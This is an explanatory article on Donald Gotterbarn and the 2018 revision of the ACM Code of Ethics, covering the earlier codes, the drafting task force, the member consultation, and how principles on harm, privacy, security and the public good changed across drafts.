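# Donald Gotterbarn and the 2018 revision of the ACM Code of Ethics

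## The 1992 Code and the reasons for revising it

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct ("the Code") sets out the ethical responsibilities of people who work in computing. It belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society that dates from 1947 and had nearly 100,000 members in 2018. In July of that year, ACM replaced the version it had used since 1992. Donald Gotterbarn, a philosopher and computing ethicist at East Tennessee State University, chaired the task force that drafted the new one.

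Members agree to follow the Code each time they renew their membership, but it binds nobody else, and a programmer can easily spend a whole career outside ACM. Data & Society, a research institute that surveyed professional ethics codes in the mid-2010s, pointed out that computing jobs rarely require membership in a professional society. ACM's most severe penalty is ending a membership, which does not stop anyone from writing software. The Code therefore has to influence people in other ways. Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues (2016), in *Making a Positive Impact*, the article that presented the first draft of the revision, listed several: teachers could use the 1992 Code to instruct students, practitioners could consult it when making decisions, and the public could judge the profession by it.

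### From policing members to educating them

ACM keeps four versions of its code of ethics in an online archive. The oldest, from 1966, is titled "Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing". A Code of Professional Conduct followed in 1972, then the 1992 Code and the Code adopted in 2018.

The 1972 code was a disciplinary document. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, a 1993 article with Gotterbarn among its four authors, explained the thinking behind codes of that kind. A profession that wanted the public to let it regulate itself needed some way to deter misconduct, and a code backed by a review board looked like the answer. According to Kremer, in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a set of lecture notes that condenses the article, the 1972 code listed violations and threatened sanctions. ACM then had trouble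 running an ethics review system, and it came to think that self-regulation depended mostly on the members' own commitment. (This is the account of people who had just written the replacement, so it is not a neutral history of the 1972 code.)

ACM's Council adopted the replacement on 16 October 1992. It contains 24 principles, or "imperatives" in the wording of the time, each a one-sentence statement of personal responsibility with explanatory guidance beneath it. They fall into four sections:

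- Eight general moral principles, such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy. None of them mentions computing, because the drafters wanted to show that computer ethics derives from ordinary ethics.
- Eight professional responsibilities, among them competence, respect for the law, peer review and thorough evaluation of a system's risks.
- Six principles for people who lead organisations. The drafters borrowed heavily here from a draft code of the International Federation for Information Processing, on the ground that most professional codes neglect organisations.
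- Two principles on compliance with the Code itself.

ACM (1992) wrote in the preamble that the Code was meant first to guide ethical decision-making and second to help judge formal complaints. Brinkman and colleagues recalled that the drafters also replaced rules that tied members to particular technologies with broad aspirations, because such rules would become outdated. ACM could still end the membership of anyone guilty of gross misconduct. Gotterbarn said in 2018 that it had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 Code, though "It didn't happen a lot".

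The 1992 Code had no paramountcy clause, which would have settled which obligation prevails when two conflict. Members facing a conflict had only the advice to think carefully about fundamental principles. The drafters expected ACM to change the guidance more often than the principles, but they set no timetable for doing so. Data & Society complained that ACM had "a provision for change but no process". That complaint was fair, since almost 24 years passed before ACM asked its members for help with an update. The institute was mistaken, however, in believing that the guidance either did not exist or was unavailable, because it appears under each principle in the text that the Council adopted.

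### Gotterbarn and the software engineering code

Gotterbarn was one of 13 members of the task force, chaired by Ronald Anderson, that wrote the 1992 Code. He would later replace that text.

Gotterbarn has a divinity degree and a doctorate in philosophy, which he received from the University of Rochester in 1971, according to Wikipedia's *Donald Gotterbarn*. In the mid-1970s he gave up teaching philosophy and became a computer consultant with no academic training in computing, as he recalled in an interview for SIGCAS's *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, an award from ACM's special interest group on computers and society. He was amazed by how important his projects were, and by how many he and his colleagues built without first considering their effects. He found this worry expressed in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. As a philosopher, he had talked about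 values without noticing that the products people build embody them. His later technical work included testing software for the US and Saudi navies and certifying software for vote-counting machines and missile defence, according to ACM's speaker biography, *Donald Gotterbarn*.

Gotterbarn therefore argued in 1991 that the core of computer ethics should be professional ethics, meaning the duties of the people who design and build systems, with matters like reliability and security at the centre. Many writers instead treated computer ethics as the study of any moral problem in which computers raise new questions, from hacking to intelligent machines. Weckert (2007), in *Computer Ethics*, judged that professional ethics never became the focus of the field but remained an important part of it. Gotterbarn's view explains why he put so much effort into codes, which address practitioners directly.

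The largest of these efforts before 2016 was the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice. By January 1994, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, a similar body within the electrical engineers' institute, had formed a joint steering committee to establish software engineering as a profession. Gotterbarn chaired one of the committee's task forces, which worked on ethical standards. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson published the third version of the code in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (1997) and asked readers for comments. The drafters had started from existing codes in computing and engineering, including the 1992 Code.

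Gotterbarn (1999) gave the chronology in *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*. The task force delivered its first version in December 1996 and circulated a second early in 1997. Both societies published the third in their magazines that November, with a ballot. A fourth followed in December, and the fifth passed a formal IEEE technical review in September 1998. ACM approved the text that autumn, in November according to Gotterbarn, or on 19 October according to Michael Davis, a philosopher who took part in the drafting. The IEEE Computer Society approved it soon afterwards.

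Few people took part in the open consultation. A worldwide call for participants brought in fewer than 60 names, according to Davis (2007), in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics*. The ballot, in magazines with perhaps 100,000 subscriptions between them, drew just over 60 replies. The IEEE review, which approached people individually, drew just under 150 votes. The consultation still changed the text, because the members who replied cut the high-minded aspirations with which the drafters had filled the second and third versions. Davis also recalled that prominent figures in the field had predicted widespread opposition to provisions that members then approved by as much as 20 to 1.

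The reviewers disagreed most about what a code is for. Some wanted a short, inspiring text that left the rest to a professional's character, and others wanted duties spelled out exactly. One reviewer asked how many tests would count as adequate testing. The task force compromised by publishing a short version and a long one together, but it refused to write specific technical standards into either. Gotterbarn argued that techniques improve so quickly that a code with such standards would probably be obsolete the day it was approved, and that officially endorsing today's methods could hold back better ones.

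Much of this came back in 2016. The task force again published numbered drafts in ACM's magazine and asked for comments, and Keith Miller, who had served on the executive committee of the 1990s project, co-wrote the article that introduced the first draft. The software engineering code had ranked the public interest above loyalty to an employer or to the profession. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, the commentary that accompanied the final text, called the obligation to the public the "final arbiter" in all decisions, and the 2016 article used the same phrase for the paramountcy clause it proposed. Both codes included a warning that they were not algorithms for settling ethical questions. The 2016 article also reused a 1997 sentence describing codes as powerful instruments if "carefully written and properly promoted". The new task force evidently built on the earlier work,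 and some of its main positions were about twenty years old.

### The case for revision

ACM's Council gave the job of updating the Code to its Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE), in a project called Code 2018. In the first public notice, on 22 September 2016, ACM (2016) asked members how technology and society had changed since 1992, told them they need not suggest wording, and described the plan as "a simple update of The Code, not a wholesale revision".

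In December, *Making a Positive Impact* made a much broader argument, based on two connected changes in the technology and in how deeply it had entered people's lives. In 1992 computers mostly sat in fixed places and were only beginning to connect to the internet. They printed bills, kept financial records and guided some military devices, and a "smart car" was one with an automatic transmission and perhaps antilock brakes. The authors thought it was reasonable then for most computing scholars to concentrate on analysing algorithms. By 2016 computers were inside human bodies, in pacemakers and insulin pumps, and people relied on them for transport, communication and war.

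The authors added that many of the newest effects were invisible, giving as examples decisions about whom the authorities audit, who receives a heart transplant, and whom a dangerous device targets, "be they cars or missiles". This bears on an assumption in the 1992 Code, where one of the principles for leaders said that everyone a system would affect should have their needs assessed while its designers were still drawing up the requirements. That works tolerably well for the clerks who will use a payroll program, but much less well for a patient on a transplant list who may not know that software has any part in the decision.

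Another reason for the revision was that software development had become global and many developers had less control over what a project would do or how it would operate. The 1992 Code consisted of statements of *personal* responsibility, and a member who doubted an assignment was to ask for changes and then decide whether to go ahead. A person who writes one component of a very large system may never see enough of it to make that judgment. The article did not state this consequence, but it is hard to see why else the loss of control would be a reason to revise a code of ethics.

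COPE had its own evidence that members wanted help, because it often received questions about how to apply the Code. In the few years before 2016, many of these concerned artificial intelligence, machine learning (building software whose behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's explicit instructions) and robotics. The authors gave no figures, but the questions still suggest a gap in the 1992 Code, which names none of these fields.

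The 1992 Code had aged less badly than the rhetoric suggests. Its guidance on privacy already told members to collect only necessary data, define how long they would keep it, and get people's consent before using it for a new purpose, so Data & Society went too far in describing the Code as silent on consent. The institute was more justified in calling much of the advice generic. Brinkman and colleagues also found some real gaps, such as the absence of free and open-source software from the two principles on intellectual property. Still, they called the Code "robust and useful" and said only that it had "not completely kept pace".

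That judgment helps explain the September promise, because an update could keep most of the principles if they were sound and the world had changed around them. Draft 1 roughly followed this approach. It added a clause on the public good and another on systems that become part of society's infrastructure, merged the two principles on intellectual property, and ended with 24 principles, the same number as in 1992.

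### Did scandals prompt the revision?

Gotterbarn said in an interview for Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* that ACM had begun the revision to keep up with rapid technical change in areas such as cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. He said it had not done so to address the recent incidents at Uber and Facebook. In the years before the adopted Code came out on 17 July 2018, Uber had faced accusations of ignoring sexual harassment, mistreating its drivers and taking trade secrets from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Congress had called Facebook to explain how the personal information of millions of users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

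The dates support him on Cambridge Analytica. The scandal broke in March 2018, about eighteen months after ACM's call for help and four months before ACM published the finished Code. The harassment and Waymo accusations against Uber became public in February 2017, after Draft 1 had appeared. Complaints about Uber's treatment of drivers are older, so the dates alone cannot rule them out as a reason for the revision, but nothing in the 2016 article suggests that they were one. The article names no company or scandal, and its examples are all devices or kinds of decision.

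Data & Society had noticed the same pattern over a longer period. In medicine, new ethics codes have tended to follow disasters, whereas the main policies in computing ethics were written before the problems they address became urgent. Gotterbarn's history fits this pattern too, since his worry about software built without thought for its effects goes back to the 1970s.

However, his statement covers only how the work began. The task force was still redrafting through 2017, while the Uber stories were in the news, and it is unclear from the dates whether those stories influenced the drafters or the people who sent in comments.

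## How the revision was organised, from the first call to adoption

COPE's standing duties include interpreting the Code, educating members about it and recommending updates, according to *ACM Code of Ethics*, a page from ACM's special interest group SIGUCCS. The ACM Council, the society's governing body, had the final say on changes to the text. It charged COPE with developing an update, and COPE set up a task force to write it.

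The public part of the work took 21 months, from the first call for help to the Council's decision:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | ACM asks its members for help |
| December 2016 | Draft 1 appears in *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine |
| 24 April 2017 | Draft 2 appears |
| 27 December 2017 | Draft 3 appears, in the magazine's January 2018 issue |
| 10 February 2018 | Comments close |
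| 22 June 2018 | The Council adopts the Code |
| 17 July 2018 | ACM announces it |

ACM itself described a slightly longer process. In the announcement, ACM (2018) called it a "two-year process", and its president, Cherri Pancake, wrote in *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, published in The Conversation, that it took more than two years. If Pancake was right, work had begun by early summer 2016, some months before the first public notice.

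### The task force and its chair

Gotterbarn chaired the task force's seven-member executive committee, whose other members were Bo Brinkman, Catherine Flick, Michael Kirkpatrick, Keith Miller, Kate Vazansky and Marty Wolf. ACM's booklet of the adopted Code lists the wider project group twice, with 19 members in the first list and 18 in the second, which omits Julia Stoyanovich. Of the people in these groups, Ron Anderson had worked on the 1992 Code, and Miller, Michael Davis and Simon Rogerson had worked on the software engineering code.

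In 2016, COPE planned to recruit experts on codes of ethics, the social issues of computing, public policy, law and philosophy. In *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, the slides for an online talk, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) described the group as practitioners and scholars of computing ethics. Under the same heading they listed ACM's own committees, companies including Google, Tata, Intel and Oracle, and other computing societies. The slide does not make clear whether the companies supplied members or only commented on drafts, and the booklet gives no affiliations that would settle it.

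The first article on the revision had promised a code that reflected "broad, intercultural professional ethics", but the core team was a poor match for that promise. In *The What, How, and Why of a Code of Ethics*, a talk given after the Code came out, Flick recalled being invited partly because the team had no non-Americans. She described herself as the key non-American voice when the committee put together the last parts of the text, although she added that the extended team was large and the consultation wide. The extended team and the consultation could catch wording that made no sense outside the United States, but a mostly American group still made the final wording choices.

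COPE could not act as much of an independent check on the draft either, because 11 of the 16 COPE members listed in the booklet were also on the task force. These were all seven members of the executive committee and four people from the wider group. Gotterbarn led the task force and also chaired COPE, the committee that had set it up. By July 2018 he shared the COPE chair with Wolf, so some documents call him the chair and others the co-chair.

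Gotterbarn chaired the project, but ACM credits the Code's principles and guidance to the task force as a whole and adds that members around the world made significant contributions. The programme for a 2020 forum published by ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, billed him as "chair and writer" of the ACM code and of a later one based on it. For the ACM code, "writer" goes further than the evidence does. He was one of several authors on each of the three articles that presented the drafts. His name comes first, out of alphabetical order, only on the third, which may mean that he took the lead in writing it. He also explained the result to the press in his own name. None of this shows who proposed or worded a particular principle.

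### Three rounds of comment

Members could answer ACM's notice of September 2016 through a web form, and the task force was to draft text from their responses. Draft 1 followed about ten weeks later, which left little time for the responses to influence it. *Making a Positive Impact* described COPE as still "establishing" the task force that had supposedly written the draft. Draft 1 was probably written by fewer people than are named in the final credits.

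The article set out a cycle of drafting, review, comment and rewriting. Two further drafts would follow at six-month intervals before a final version went to the Council. The drafters underlined their suggested additions so that readers could compare them with the 1992 Code. They asked for comments through a page on COPE's website, especially from ACM members but also from anyone outside ACM with a particular interest.

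Draft 2 came sooner than planned, less than five months later, when Brinkman, Flick and colleagues asked members for more advice in *Listening to Professional Voices* (2017). Commenters could still write to COPE's website or email the chair, but now they could also argue with one another on a public discussion site. The task force also held focus groups and workshops at ETHICOMP, a conference series on the ethics of computing, and at SIGCSE, ACM's group for computer science education. These were good places to find informed critics but less good for finding out what an ordinary programmer thought, since most attendees study computing ethics or teach computing.

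In October 2017 six members of the executive committee used *Dynamic Technology Challenges Static Codes of Ethics* (Brinkman, Flick and colleagues, 2017) to invite feedback on both their proposed changes and the suggestions other people had sent in about Draft 1. Readers could thus respond to somebody else's idea before the next draft appeared.

Draft 3 came out eight months after Draft 2. Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues (2017) presented it in *ACM Code of Ethics*, and ACM (2017) posted Drafts 2 and 3 side by side with footnotes explaining the changes. In this last public round, anyone could use the discussion board, and ACM members, including those in student chapters, could also take an online survey about the specific principles. The board and survey closed on 10 February 2018, about six weeks after the draft's release.

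With each draft, the task force published an article explaining the main changes, and in the second and third articles it also described requests it had turned down. The comments themselves are harder to examine because ACM now marks the Code 2018 category on its discussion site as complete and lists no topics under it.

### How many people answered

The best figures for the Draft 3 survey come from a case study submitted to REF, the national assessment of research at British universities. According to the case study, the survey went to all of the roughly 75,000 members who had agreed to receive email from ACM, and drew about 4,500 responses. Universities submit these case studies to show that their research had an effect, so they have a reason to make the survey sound large. But Flick, who analysed the responses, gave a similar count of over 4,000 in her talk.

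That is a response rate of about 6%. Fewer than one in twenty of ACM's nearly 100,000 members answered the survey, so Xconomy's report that the committee had "surveyed" them is easy to misread. The response was still far larger than the 60 or so replies to the ballot on the software engineering code twenty years earlier.

There is no comparable number for the earlier rounds. The articles on Drafts 2 and 3 summarise what commenters wanted but do not give the number of comments or how many people made each point, so a reader cannot tell how many people made a request described as "frequent".

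The missing numbers matter because one of the guiding principles of Code 2018 was that the text should express "the consensus of the computing profession on ethical issues". Gotterbarn and Wolf said in 2020 that members had given their "overwhelming assent", and added that "disagree" sometimes meant a member thought the position too weak. That is quite plausible, but they gave no percentages, so nobody outside the committee can tell whether 95% or 60% of respondents supported a given principle, or whether members in India or Brazil answered differently from members in the United States. Even near-unanimous results would cover only the ACM members who chose to answer, not the whole computing profession.

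A second difficulty, which better statistics would not fix, is that the survey covered Draft 3, and the executive committee changed the wording again before the Council saw it. The phrase "machine learning", for instance, entered the Code only after comments had closed. Any agreement with the final wording of such passages has to be inferred from agreement with an earlier version.

The committee did not treat the responses as votes. Flick said that the loudest objections concerned the principle on discrimination and came from a "tiny minority" who disliked its attention to diversity. In Flick's words, the committee "paid attention to it, and then we dismissed it". That is a reasonable way to write a code of ethics, but it means the adopted Code reflects the drafters' judgment as well as members' opinions.

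ACM cannot document a consensus on the draft, because the consultation was much better suited to finding faults in the text than to measuring agreement with it. The low response is not evidence of hidden opposition, since members who hated the draft had an easy way to say so.

### The Council's decision

The Council adopted the Code on 22 June 2018, a little over four months after comments closed. The plan published in 2016 had provided for the Council's approval and never mentioned a vote of the membership. The Council was a small body: ACM's booklet lists 17 members, among them Eugene Spafford, who had also served on the task force. (ACM printed the booklet later that summer, so the list may not match exactly the people who made the decision in June.)

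Individual members accept the Code when they renew, which *Making a Positive Impact* treated as consent to a social contract. This consent is fairly weak, because a member who dislikes one principle can only accept the whole Code or give up the other benefits of membership.

ACM held the text back for nearly four weeks, then released it with a publicity campaign. In a message reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM’s New Name*, ACM headquarters announced that the Code would go live at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 17 July and asked readers to share it with colleagues and post under the hashtag #IReadTheCode. ACM also sent the printed booklet to about 75,000 members with its magazine, according to the REF case study.

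### Teaching people to use it

The drafters worried from the start that the new Code would go unread, and warned in 2016 that a code has little influence if it "languishes on an unvisited website". They said ACM had already begun a separate Integrity Project to promote ethical behaviour in computing, which would make webinars, videos and podcasts for schools and industry and support the launch of the new Code. The full title of a short piece, *All hands on deck for ACM Ethics* (Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues, 2016), suggests that enforcement was a third strand of work, since it lists revising enforcement alongside updating the Code and promoting integrity.

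By the time the booklet appeared, COPE had a collection of case studies and a blog, "Ask an Ethicist", to which people could send dilemmas from their own work. Kirkpatrick, the committee's education coordinator, introduced the booklet's cases with a four-step method called CARE: consider who is affected, analyse how the Code applies, review the possible actions, and evaluate the decision.

In one case, a hosting company called Rogue Services promises its customers that their sites will stay up "no matter what", and most of them use it for malware and spam. The company refuses every request to intervene, and its country's laws do not adequately prohibit what it does, so a team of security vendors and government organisations builds a worm to destroy the malicious services.

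The analysis starts with the people the worm could hurt, including the honest retailers who also use Rogue and other providers if it escapes. It then turns to two principles. The one on harm requires anyone who causes harm deliberately to make sure that it is ethically justified, and the one on access allows unauthorised entry only for a compelling reason of public good. The worm passes both tests in the booklet's view, but the team should turn to it only after other approaches have failed, confine it to Rogue's systems and add precautions to protect the retailers' data. (In the real incident behind the case, in November 2008, nobody needed a worm. The company that connected the web host McColo to the internet cut it off, which disrupted several of the world's largest networks of hijacked computers.)

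Much of the later work was aimed at teachers. *ACM Code of Ethics* (Wolf, Gotterbarn and Kirkpatrick, 2019) describes a session planned for the SIGCSE conference that February, in which participants would help write guidelines for teaching the Code at every level from kindergarten to the PhD. In their talk the following year, Gotterbarn and Wolf addressed employers. They suggested that teams identify the principles relevant to a project and write them into its requirements, so that people would be reminded of them more often than by fifteen minutes of ethics training a year.

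### Adoption by other societies

In 2020 the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members include national computing societies, adopted the text of the 2018 Code. The drafters of the 1992 Code had borrowed from IFIP.

Kreps (2021), in *IFIP Code of Ethics*, described how IFIP came to adopt a version of the ACM Code. David Kreps, who chaired IFIP's technical committee on computing and society, saw that the ACM Code could complete a project IFIP had begun in 1988. His committee approved the idea in June 2019. Gotterbarn, by then chair of IFIP's working group on ethics codes, won that group's unanimous support and joined Kreps in putting the proposal to the General Assembly in Kyiv later that year. The Assembly set up a group of four to adapt the text, led by Kreps, with Gotterbarn, Moira de Roche and Margaret Havey as the other members. They consulted member societies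 during 2020 and wrote a new prologue, but kept the ACM Code's structure and most of its wording. The General Assembly adopted the result on 24 September 2020. Kreps, de Roche and colleagues (2021) published it in *IFIP Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, with all four named as editors.

Gotterbarn's part here is easier to identify than in the ACM project, because Kreps recorded who proposed what. Gotterbarn advocated for the text and was one of four people who adapted it, under someone else's leadership.

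IFIP's decision is some evidence that the Code works outside the United States. The Finnish society's ethics group reviewed the Code line by line, found no reason to reject it and judged it independent of culture. But IFIP was hardly disinterested, since it had taken part in ACM's consultation, ACM was one of its members, and the chair of the original task force was among the people proposing adoption.

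IFIP required members of its General Assembly to follow its code and told national societies they could adopt it, borrow from it or just refer to it. When IFIP announced the code in February 2021, its president said that societies in Finland, Japan, South Africa and the Netherlands planned to adopt all or part of it, according to CIPS's *IFIP Launches Global Code of Ethics for ICT Sector*.

The South African society, IITPSA, adopted IFIP's version under its own name that July. ACM's drafters had written an aspirational code, with ideals to guide a professional's judgment, but IITPSA (2021) called its version "prescriptive" and warned members that they could face sanctions for breaching any of its conditions. It put its non-binding advice in a separate code of good practice.

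## How comments changed the principles, and which requests were refused

In Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, the drafters changed their position on whether a computing professional may ever cause harm deliberately.

| Version | Principle 1.2 on deliberate harm |
|---|---|
| 1992 Code | Prohibits uses of computing that harm users, the public, employees or employers |
| Draft 1 | Keeps the prohibition and extends it to all other stakeholders |
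| Draft 2 | Drops the prohibition and gives only "unjustified" death, loss and damage as examples of harm |
| Draft 3 | Allows deliberate harm if it is ethically justified, and requires people to minimise *unintended* harm |
| Adopted Code | Allows deliberate harm if it is ethically justified, and requires people to minimise *all* harm |

Read literally, the 1992 Code's prohibition on causing harm ruled out missile guidance and a program that shuts down a criminal's server. The drafters first relaxed the principle in Draft 2, where they deleted the prohibition and put the word "unjustified" in front of each example of harm. In *Listening to Professional Voices*, they explained that causing harm is sometimes ethical, gave self-defence and a just war as the usual examples, and said they had modified the principle to reflect these exceptions, though the draft mentioned neither.

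This was evidently too subtle, since some commenters still thought the principle was inconsistent with military and police work. For Draft 3 the task force added a sentence requiring the people responsible for systems that cause harm by design to ensure that the harm was ethically justified and to minimise any unintended harm. In a footnote to its comparison of the two drafts, ACM said it added the sentence "to make clear that the Code does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

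Other commenters had pointed out that almost every system does some harm. In the article on Draft 3, Gotterbarn and colleagues said the task force had responded by defining intended and unintended harm more precisely and asking professionals to minimise unintended harm. But the new sentence did not require them to minimise intended harm.

### Becker's objections

Christoph Becker of the University of Toronto pointed out that Draft 3's version of Principle 1.2 required people to minimise only the harm they did not intend. In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018), he imagined a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. He argued that this wording would make the hydrogen bomb look more appealing. He accepted that other principles would suggest otherwise, but asked how sensible a principle could be if it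 did not require people to minimise all harm.

The adopted Code does require this. Becker called the change much needed but could not find out what had caused it. Some of the Code's authors had responded to his early criticism by saying that the Code needed to include military personnel. In July 2018 he sent the ACM ethics team a detailed argument and received no reply.

He had also criticised Draft 3 in a Twitter thread, which he dates to June 2018 in a footnote and to July in his reference list. The number in a Twitter thread's web address encodes the time of posting, which for this thread was 5 July, almost two weeks after the Council adopted the Code. The thread therefore cannot explain the change unless ACM edited the text between adoption and release. More likely, somebody else had spotted the same problem.

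ACM's booklet still uses some of the old wording when it refers to a duty to minimise "unintended harm" in its analysis of the worm attack on Rogue Services. The booklet also has a classroom exercise about the kind of reading Becker feared. Pat, a programmer writing guidance software for a bomb that destroys an area 1,000 metres across, decides that accurate targeting is unnecessary and that principle 1.2 allows the intentional harm. Students have to search the rest of the Code for what Pat has missed, although they hardly need to under the adopted wording, since careless targeting already fails to minimise harm.

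Becker's other objections apply to the adopted Code as well. He argued that the principle lacks a test of proportionality, meaning a requirement that the good outweigh the harm. He took this test from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers use to judge actions with harmful side effects. One could reply that no harm is "ethically justified" if it is out of proportion to the good, so the Code already implies the test. But a programmer who has never studied ethics would not learn that from the text, and one more clause would have made it explicit. (The clause would not have reconciled the Code with double effect, which traditionally forbids intending harm as a means to a good end.)

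Becker made a stronger point in asking who decides that a harm is justified. An ethics board decides whether academics may run experiments that put people at more than minimal risk. Principle 1.2 leaves the decision about harm to "those responsible" for the system. Elsewhere the Code encourages peer and stakeholder review "whenever appropriate", but a weapons developer could follow that advice without consulting anyone outside the company.

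Becker also argued that principle 1.2 fails the Code's own test for rules. Under principle 2.3, a rule may be unethical if it has an inadequate moral basis or causes recognisable harm. This argument is weak, because principle 1.2 permits some harm but never requires it. An engineer who thinks a weapon is unjustified can refuse to build it without breaking the principle. Becker also quoted principle 2.3 from Draft 3, where the harm had to be one that a person could mitigate by breaking the rule. In the adopted Code, that condition is gone, and people should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before they violate it.

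Becker also raised a smaller objection that is harder to answer. The Code defines harm as negative consequences, but its examples are all of *unjustified* injury, destruction and damage. If harm has to be unjustified, the Code's instruction to make sure that deliberate harm is justified makes no sense. Becker thought "unjustified" was left over from versions that did not discuss intentional harm, but the drafters had added it in Draft 2 to allow for self-defence and war. They could have removed it once Draft 3 dealt with deliberate harm explicitly.

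### Discrimination, intellectual property and privacy

Principle 1.4 kept its 1992 wording, "Be fair and take action not to discriminate". Since "discriminate" can also mean to exercise judgment, Draft 1 had added "unfairly" at the end. Commenters thought this was worse, because people could use it as a loophole to defend discrimination they considered fair. Draft 2 restored the 1992 wording and used the phrase "prejudicial discrimination" in the guidance instead.

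Many commenters also wanted the Code to mention harassment. Draft 2 classed sexual harassment as a form of discrimination because it denies people fair access to the places where it happens. The accompanying article claimed that the principle also covered bullying, such as an editor making unreasonable demands of a junior researcher, but neither Draft 2 nor Draft 3 contains the word "bullying". The adopted Code does, and it adds that even careful decision processes need a way for people to seek redress.

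Draft 1 combined two principles from the 1992 Code into a duty to honour intellectual property rights and give proper credit. People on several sides of the copyright debate criticised it. In Draft 2, the drafters instead based the principle on the effort people put into new ideas and creative works. Creators might choose a patent, an open-source licence or no protection, and other professionals should respect that choice. The drafters said they were moving away from listing specific legal methods, yet Draft 2 still listed copyrights, patents and trade secrets, and oddly described them as ways of giving credit. The adopted Code separates giving credit from respecting legal protections, and bars people from claiming private ownership of work that others have shared as a public resource.

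The guidance on privacy became stricter with almost every version. The 1992 Code required procedures that let people review their records and correct mistakes, and Draft 2 added a way to opt out of automatic data collection. With an opt-out, anyone who never finds the setting counts as having agreed. Draft 3 therefore replaced the opt-out with informed consent, and Gotterbarn and colleagues warned that a long and unintelligible privacy policy would not be enough.

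Some commenters asked for a "right to be forgotten", which is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The task force thought the term was too closely tied to particular legislation, but it accepted most of the substance and required procedures for removing data "where appropriate". The adopted Code omits "where appropriate". Gotterbarn told Xconomy that the privacy guidance intentionally followed the GDPR, but it goes further than the GDPR on deletion, because the GDPR lets organisations keep data in some circumstances, such as when another law requires it.

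### Security, old systems and a letter from Montreal

In Draft 2 the task force refused to add a principle on cybersecurity, arguing that people could work out the right conduct from the general principles. Within eight months it changed its mind, and Draft 3 included a new principle, 2.9, on designing systems that are "robustly and usably secure". The guidance was short and mostly about usability, since security features do not help if they are too confusing or slow to use. The adopted Code adds monitoring, patching, ways to report vulnerabilities and prompt notice to people affected by a breach. It also says that where misuse is predictable or unavoidable, the best choice may be not to build the system.

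Draft 3 also added principle 3.6, on retiring old systems. Commenters had pointed out that companies sometimes have to stop supporting software that people, often in poorer places, still depend on. Under the draft, developers should look for alternatives, help users move to another system and warn them of the risks of staying. Users should also keep checking whether their systems were still viable, which was a strange demand in a code for computing professionals. Under the adopted Code, professionals should help users do this checking and warn them "long before support ends". The principle also covers interface changes, removed features and updates, which affect far more people than the retirement of a whole system.

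Alexander Simonelis, a member in Montreal, opposed all of these changes in *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, a letter to ACM's magazine. He complained that Draft 3 would have members enforce hiring quotas, create "safe spaces", police harassment and ensure the public good, although they were not lawyers, police officers or elected leaders. He wrote that ACM was a computing society and that the draft failed to address security and hacking "in any significant new way".

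Catherine Flick and Keith Miller replied for the drafters. They argued that computing professionals can help lawyers and politicians, who do not always understand complex systems, and can apply ideas such as harm and dignity in their own technical decisions. They also thought he had misread the Code in many of his claims.

Flick and Miller were right about some of Simonelis's complaints. Draft 3 encouraged people to build diverse teams but had no quotas. Simonelis also objected to duties on privacy and social responsibility that were already in the 1992 Code he wanted to keep. His complaint about security was wrong as he put it, because principle 2.9 was new and entirely about security, but he could fairly have called its guidance thin. Flick and Miller did not mention this principle, though it would have been their easiest rebuttal.

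Flick later said that the committee had dismissed objections to the attention it gave to diversity. Yet Draft 3's call for "safe, inclusive spaces" is not in the adopted Code, which instead asks professionals to "foster fair participation of all people". The new wording sounds less like a campus policy. The published explanations do not link the change to Simonelis or anyone else.

### The public good

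Draft 1 addressed the priority of the public good in principle 3.4, which made it "a central concern" in all computing work. The drafters called the obligation to the public the final arbiter, but the wording was too weak for that, because another central concern could outweigh it. The principle was also in the section for leaders, and only the preamble extended the idea to everyone else.

Draft 2 moved the clause to 3.1 to give it more emphasis. Draft 3 changed "a central concern" to "the central concern" and put the public good at the start of the preamble. The adopted Code keeps the stronger wording and addresses the section to every computing professional, "especially one acting as a leader".

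Commenters repeatedly asked what the public good meant. The task force at first declined to define it, or to define harm more precisely, because social values change and exact definitions would make the Code "much more like an algorithm". This reasoning is not very convincing, since a definition can narrow a question without settling every case, and Draft 2 already contained short definitions of harm, dignity and leaders.

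The article on Draft 3 gave a better answer to people who thought the term was too vague to mean anything. The drafters could use a broad term, write for a few societies, try to list every relevant society, or stop mentioning society. They chose the broad term, explained that "the public" meant all affected people, and maintained that some notion of good "resonates with people" despite their differences.

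This was probably the least bad choice for a worldwide code, but it settles only whose interests count, not how to weigh them. A facial recognition system might help the police find missing children and also track protesters, and both groups belong to the public. Since Draft 2, principle 1.1 has asked professionals to give extra attention and priority to disadvantaged groups when interests conflict. The drafters took this from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. The Code's version is much weaker than his, but it is the closest the text comes to a method for deciding what the public good requires.

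### "Must", "should" and the business card

Some commenters were concerned about how the drafters used "must" and "should". Gotterbarn and colleagues counted 3 uses of "must" and 76 of "should" in Draft 3, and defended the imbalance by arguing that principles can conflict.

Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw in a hospital system that will take a month to fix. Draft 3 called for full disclosure of a system's problems, but it also called for avoiding harm, and announcing the flaw now would help attackers. If both duties were a "must", the engineer would violate the Code whatever happened. With "should", the engineer can let one duty yield and explain why. (The adopted Code eases this particular conflict by limiting disclosure to "the appropriate parties".)

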